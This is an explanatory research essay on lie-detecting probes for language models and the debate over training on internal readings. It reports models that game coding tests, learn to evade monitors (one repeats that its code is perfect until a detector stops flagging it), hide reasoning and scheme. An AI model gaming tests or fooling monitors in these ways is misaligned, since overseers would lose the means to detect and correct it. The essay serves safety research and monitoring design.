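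**New kinds of deception.** The near-perfect AUCs after honesty training against probes were measured on examples from a familiar source. When developers hold out kinds of deception for testing, they should include lies the model learned in training as well as lies it was instructed to tell.

A probe that played no part in training may still miss the same lies as the training probe if it was fitted on the same labelled texts. An independent detector should use different labels or read something other than activations, such as the model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, though they call doing so an important next step. Their detectors did badly on models trained to lie, even though nothing in that training had rewarded evading detection.

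**Recall at a low false-positive rate.** The developer should set the threshold on separate honest text before looking at the lies in the test set. A threshold set this way can carry over to new data, but does not always. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 5% of honest FIBS examples, then tested the probes on politically sensitive questions. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe caught at least 86% of the false answers and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. On Qwen3.5-2B, the same method flagged most honest answers.

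**Shuffled labels.** Hewitt and Liang proposed a version of this test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a fixed random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

Shuffling all the labels can fail to reveal that a probe recognises the scenario instead of lying. Suppose half of the examples come from a trading scenario in which 90% of responses are lies, and half from ordinary chat in which 10% are. A probe that recognises only the scenario has an AUC of 0.90. If a researcher shuffles all the labels and trains a new probe on them, it scores 0.5, so the original probe appears to detect lying. Shuffling labels only within each scenario reveals the shortcut, because each scenario keeps its share of lies and a probe that recognises only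 the scenario still scores 0.90.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control to check whether probes were only recognising a token's position in the text. The real probes' AUCs exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. In the wrong-answer study, all of a copy's examples have the same label, so shuffling labels within each copy would change nothing. The control would expose the flaw by scoring as high as the real probe.

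**Verified beliefs.** Smith and colleagues compare some trained models to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because this gets it into the garden. The owner wrongly believes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may not be trying to cause that belief. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise, so they think it may have sincerely adopted the new identity.

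Errors in the answer key can also cause honest answers to be labelled as lies. In one dataset from *Liars' Bench*, a wrong answer given under pressure counts as a lie. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A model's own confessions aren't reliable either. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, Llama 3.3 70B, the model in Apollo's study, confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions.

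*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that probing alone can't show that a model uses the information a probe reads, because that information may be left over from earlier processing. In the experiment where the model took on the persona of a scholar from the year 1500, for example, removing the truth directions barely reduced the persona's effect on the answers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of learned features. They ranked these features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depended on them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

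Removing the features that the probe and the model both use changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. So the probe read some features that the model uses, but most of the probe's top features had little effect on the answer. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true.

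*Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction from a model's activations can't show whether the model needs the information. A developer should fit a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still works, some of the information remains, so even if the model's answers stay the same, that doesn't show that the model doesn't use it.

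## Should internal readings be kept out of training?

Several of these tests need a detector that was not used in training. Some people who write about AI safety go further and argue that developers should never train on internal readings. The best-known version of this rule is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, distinguishes a model's final output, the process that produced it, and the techniques people use to examine that process. He argues that developers may train on the output, but never on the process or on what the techniques reveal about it, because people rely on those techniques to detect misbehavior and a model trained on them learns to defeat them.

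For activations, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers need some measure of honesty that training has not optimised.
2. Readings of activations are the best candidate for that measure.
3. Training on one such reading spoils it, along with similar readings.
4. The improvement in the model's behaviour isn't worth this loss.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that developers should keep some checks on a model out of its training. They disagree about which checks to keep out and how much damage training on the rest would do.

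### Why keep a measure in reserve

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes how a model trained not to scheme, that is, not to hide its misaligned aims, may stop scheming or may learn to scheme better. The model could score well on the measure used in training in either case, so developers need a different measure to tell which happened.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses an analogy to explain why checking a model with a detector differs from training on it. If someone looking for a French speaker asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first one who can do it probably speaks French. If they instead put up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can translate it, the next passer-by will look it up with ChatGPT. The reward encourages people to pass the test without knowing French,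 and training on a detector similarly pushes a model to pass without being aligned.

But checking alone may achieve little. After a model passes a check, the odds that it is honest are

odds before the check × (chance that an honest model passes) / (chance that a dishonest model passes)

MacDermott considers the objection that aligned models may be rare and detectors poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. If 95% of aligned models and 5% of misaligned ones pass, a pass still raises the chance to only 16%, and a developer would have to train 17 models on average to find one that passed. Developers therefore also need training methods that make honest models more common.

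Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want, and that there is no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Activations might help developers specify things they can't specify from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

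*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, so developers have to choose which ones to leave out. That choice affects how well they can measure alignment later and how much retraining will cost.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively suggests that training on proxies may be safe if they are strong and diverse enough, though it says developers should keep some for evaluation. One participant in these discussions thought that with enough diversity, developers might be able to train on all of them. But a developer who did so would have no independent way to check whether the training had worked.

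### Are activations the right measure to reserve?

A commenter under Nanda's post gave a reason to keep activations in particular out of training. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may only have learned to disguise its activations, and developers have no deeper signal to check.

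Written reasoning is also becoming a less useful fallback. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that tools for reading activations have become more urgent.

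In February 2026, Nanda doubted that those tools were good enough to serve as a test, and did not trust any lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and Nanda considered these uses experimental. Spoiling a test by training on it does less harm if nobody could rely on the test anyway.

This objection has weakened since then, but it still has force. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May that their text explanations of activations had helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The explanations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. Lie detection works less well, as the near-chance results on Cooney and colleagues' trained liars show. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical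 primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

A company gains little by keeping a detector in reserve if it would ignore the detector's alarms. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals may not persuade many people to take strong and expensive action. Redwood still sees uses for such evidence. It could persuade some staff at AI companies, and researchers could study ways to remove misalignment by repeatedly testing against a detector, or even training against it.

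### How far the damage spreads

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky summed up the worry: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes this and agrees that the straightforward way of training on internal readings is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for interpretability tools so good that training could not hide bad thoughts from them, but he considers such tools a long shot.

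Byrnes defends a different design, based on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to activity inside the brain's own model of the world, much as a probe reads activations. In Byrnes's account, this doesn't make the signal unreliable because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The reward system reads beliefs to set the reward, which changes desires but doesn't directly change beliefs. So the reward puts no direct pressure on beliefs to look different to the reward system.

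In a language model, by contrast, the same weights produce both the activations the detector reads and the model's behavior. A commenter suggested using gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, to update a model's desires without changing its beliefs. But the commenter acknowledged that a model may not have parameters that separate the two, and that it may be hard to build a competitive model that does.

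In a later correction, Byrnes noted that if the system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will still reinforce it. Even this design therefore has the problem described earlier for probes used as rewards. The mechanism isn't fully reliable in people either. Byrnes thinks some people learn habits of attention that avoid triggering an overwhelming social reaction, while still fully understanding that someone is angry with them.

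*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods remove much more misalignment than others for the same loss of interpretability. In its example, a model cheats in 16 of its first 32 attempts at a task. A probe that is right 95% of the time will label about 15 of the 16 honest attempts as honest, along with about one of the 16 cheating attempts. Rewarding the attempts labeled honest therefore mostly rewards honesty.

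That calculation applies only to the start of training, before the model has had time to find ways of cheating that earn reward and that the probe misses. The post also acknowledges that the argument probably fails for a superintelligence that actively works out how to fool the probe.

Another view is that the damage from training on a reading depends on how shallow the reading is. A model can easily evade a detector if it can change the features the detector reads without harming its thinking. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models evaded a frozen probe that read a single linear direction. Such a probe is a weak choice for detecting something like resistance to shutdown, which a model may have strong reasons to keep. A detector that reads structure the model needs for its task should be harder to evade. One supporter of this view would ask anyone who trains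 on a probe to explain why its features are more robust than the misbehaviour, and expects that almost nobody could.

The commenter who wanted to reserve activations also worried that companies put the burden of proof in the wrong place, by assuming that a useful method does no damage until someone shows that it does. The commenter thought that if training on a probe appeared to stop a model from cheating, companies would probably use it even without a held-out detector they were confident in.

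Nanda answered that interpretability isn't a single technique. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or tools that translate activations into text might still work, and a probe for one concept might keep working after training against a probe for another. Nanda added that other researchers could easily check for damage, but that finding some wouldn't be enough to rule a method out. They would also have to show that the method had failed at its purpose, or that the tool it broke was important.

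### A laboratory with three detectors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a less restrictive rule than Mowshowitz's. As quoted in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, he says developers should keep some test that they don't train on, and shouldn't train on "anything remotely similar to it either". This rule lets developers use some internal readings in training, but they have to know which detectors are similar to that test.

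Suppose a laboratory has three lie detectors. A is a linear probe, B is a probe at another layer with different training labels, and C is a language model that reads transcripts. Each misses 10% of lies. The laboratory trains on A, and in the worst case the model stops telling lies that A catches and tells only lies that A misses. B's usefulness now depends on how often it misses those particular lies, which is

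m + φ(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each detector on all lies, here 0.1, and φ is the correlation between A's misses and B's.

| Correlation between A's and B's misses | Share of all lies that B misses | Share of A's missed lies that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 82% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 nearly triples B's miss rate. The laboratory also has to know how often B and C miss the same lies. If each misses 55% of the lies that A misses, both could miss anywhere from 10% to 55% of them.

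Measuring this takes many labelled lies. Out of 1,000, A would miss about 100, enough to estimate B's miss rate on them to within about ten percentage points. If A missed only 1%, just ten would be left to test B on.

Those labelled lies come from the model before training, and training against A may change how the model writes. B and C could then get worse even if they started with different blind spots. A study at Aether Research, the source of the Kokotajlo quotation, looked for this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could cheat by writing the answer to a visible test directly into its code. The model earned a reward for passing the test, minus a penalty based on one detector's suspicion score.

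The study followed six detectors. Four were language models reading transcripts, with Claude Haiku 3 (AUC 0.90) and the stronger DeepSeek-chat (AUC 0.99) each used with and without access to the model's reasoning. The other two were linear probes that read a frozen copy of the original model, so they could get worse only because the text had changed, not because activations had drifted.

The researchers measured how well a detector separates cheating from honest code with

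d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest code) / spread

If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), as in the earlier drift example. Training against a probe lowered d′ for all the language-model detectors, and training against the weak language model lowered d′ for the probes. Training against the strong language model seemed to improve most of the other detectors.

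In one run, the researchers trained against Haiku 3 with access to the reasoning. The model began to repeat, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. Haiku 3 no longer detected the cheating. DeepSeek-chat still did, but it also rated honest code as more suspicious, because the model wrote the same assurances about that code. DeepSeek-chat's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Both probes gave high scores to everything and no longer separated cheating from honest code. If a laboratory had used Haiku 3 as detector A and the two probes as B and C, none of the three would have worked.

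Such outcomes weren't typical. The researchers think that a company that trains on language-model detectors and evaluates with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. But they couldn't have predicted before the experiments which combinations would do damage, and their estimates are uncertain because they come from a few dozen runs with one model in one environment. They recommend that developers have theoretical or empirical grounds for expecting a held-out detector to keep working. This laboratory could, for example, train a test model against A and check that B and C still catch its known lies.

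The study also suggests that when held-out detectors get worse, they more often give cheating lower scores than lose the ability to rank it above honest code. If so, resetting their thresholds after training could make some of them useful again. The damage tended to build up gradually, so checking B and C a few times during a run could catch it early. But if the laboratory adjusts the training after each check, it is in effect optimising for B and C as well. One participant in the wider debate would therefore train on almost no detectors, use some to compare training methods, and keep the best for raising an alarm.

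Supporters of training on probes argue that probes are easier to keep independent of one another than detectors that read written reasoning. If training moves a computation out of the written reasoning and into the activations, every detector that reads only the reasoning will miss it. But a developer can fit new probes on different data and at different layers. How independent those new probes would be is still an open question.

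### When the gain might repay the loss

A commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggested a simple way to compare the two uses of a detector. Suppose that without training on the detector, a new model is honest with probability p_a, dishonest and caught with probability p_c, and dishonest but missed with probability p_u. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will end up with a dishonest model with probability

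p_u / (1 − p_c)

Training on the detector is better only if it produces a dishonest model less often than this.

The table uses invented numbers. Without training on detector A, 50% of new models are honest, A catches 40%, and the remaining 10% are dishonest models that A misses. With training on A, 80% are honest, and A misses the 20% that are dishonest. A second detector, C, catches half of the dishonest models that A misses. Neither detector raises false alarms.

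| Policy | Chance that the released model is dishonest | Models trained per release |
|---|---|---|
| Check with A | 17% | 1.7 |
| Train on A, with no other check | 20% | 1.0 |
| Check with A and C | 9% | 1.8 |
| Train on A, check with C | 11% | 1.1 |

With these numbers, using both detectors as checks gives the safest model, but the developer discards almost half of the models it trains. The last policy could tempt a company whose training runs are very expensive. That policy would also become the safest if training on A made 90% of models honest instead of 80%, because the chance of releasing a dishonest one would fall to 5%. Which policy is safest therefore depends on how well training on A works and on whether C still works afterwards.

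The post's author objected that a real model can behave well in some situations and badly in others, rather than being simply honest or dishonest. That makes the probabilities harder to define, but a developer still has to weigh the same drawbacks.

Developers can also act on an alarm without training on it. Another commenter proposed watching a cheating detector during reinforcement learning and stopping the training when its readings rise. The developers would find the tasks that let the model cheat, fix them, and restart from a point before the cheating began. Cheating that the detector misses could still survive, but the model would get no reward for hiding from the detector.

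The purpose of the training may matter too. Nanda speculates that training on internals to improve ordinary skills, such as writing cleaner code, would harm auditing less than training on them to make a model safe. Nanda considers training to prevent cheating a borderline case that might damage deception detectors.

Some people also argue that a held-out detector becomes less useful over time, because models eventually learn whatever lets them pass it. They conclude that developers might as well train on the detector once it can reveal little more. This argument only supports training on a detector late in its useful life, and developers would need another detector to know when that point had come.

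### What developers do

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade detection.

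Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even so, training that made Claude's activations harder to read could weaken a safeguard already in use, which was less of a concern when Nanda was writing.

Goodfire openly uses probe scores as rewards. It did so in its work on hallucinations and has since reproduced that method on Silico, its platform for training models. One critic feared that the company would sell such methods to the leading AI developers. Nanda, who had talked to Goodfire, was fairly sure that this wasn't its main plan.

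Nanda also thought it very unlikely that the leading developers would soon use internals to train their best models, because their training systems are complex and expensive to disrupt. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this would be easier than passing gradients through the probe, but still expected companies to avoid it unless the gain was significant.

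A company that decides to keep a reading out of training also has to make sure that it stays out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which Anthropic failed to do this with written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward function access to the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such training at all.

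Redwood notes that Anthropic reported the problems openly and didn't rely much on written reasoning in its risk assessments. It credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Redwood mainly worries that similar mistakes will become more likely and more dangerous as AI systems take over more of the development work.

Redwood estimates that a process for catching most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 examples look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have only a 1% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of samples.

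A more sensitive check is to change only the written reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. Developers could adapt this for a held-out probe by changing the probe's score and recomputing the reward. They would also have to look for indirect routes into training, such as someone using the probe to choose transcripts for the next model's training data.
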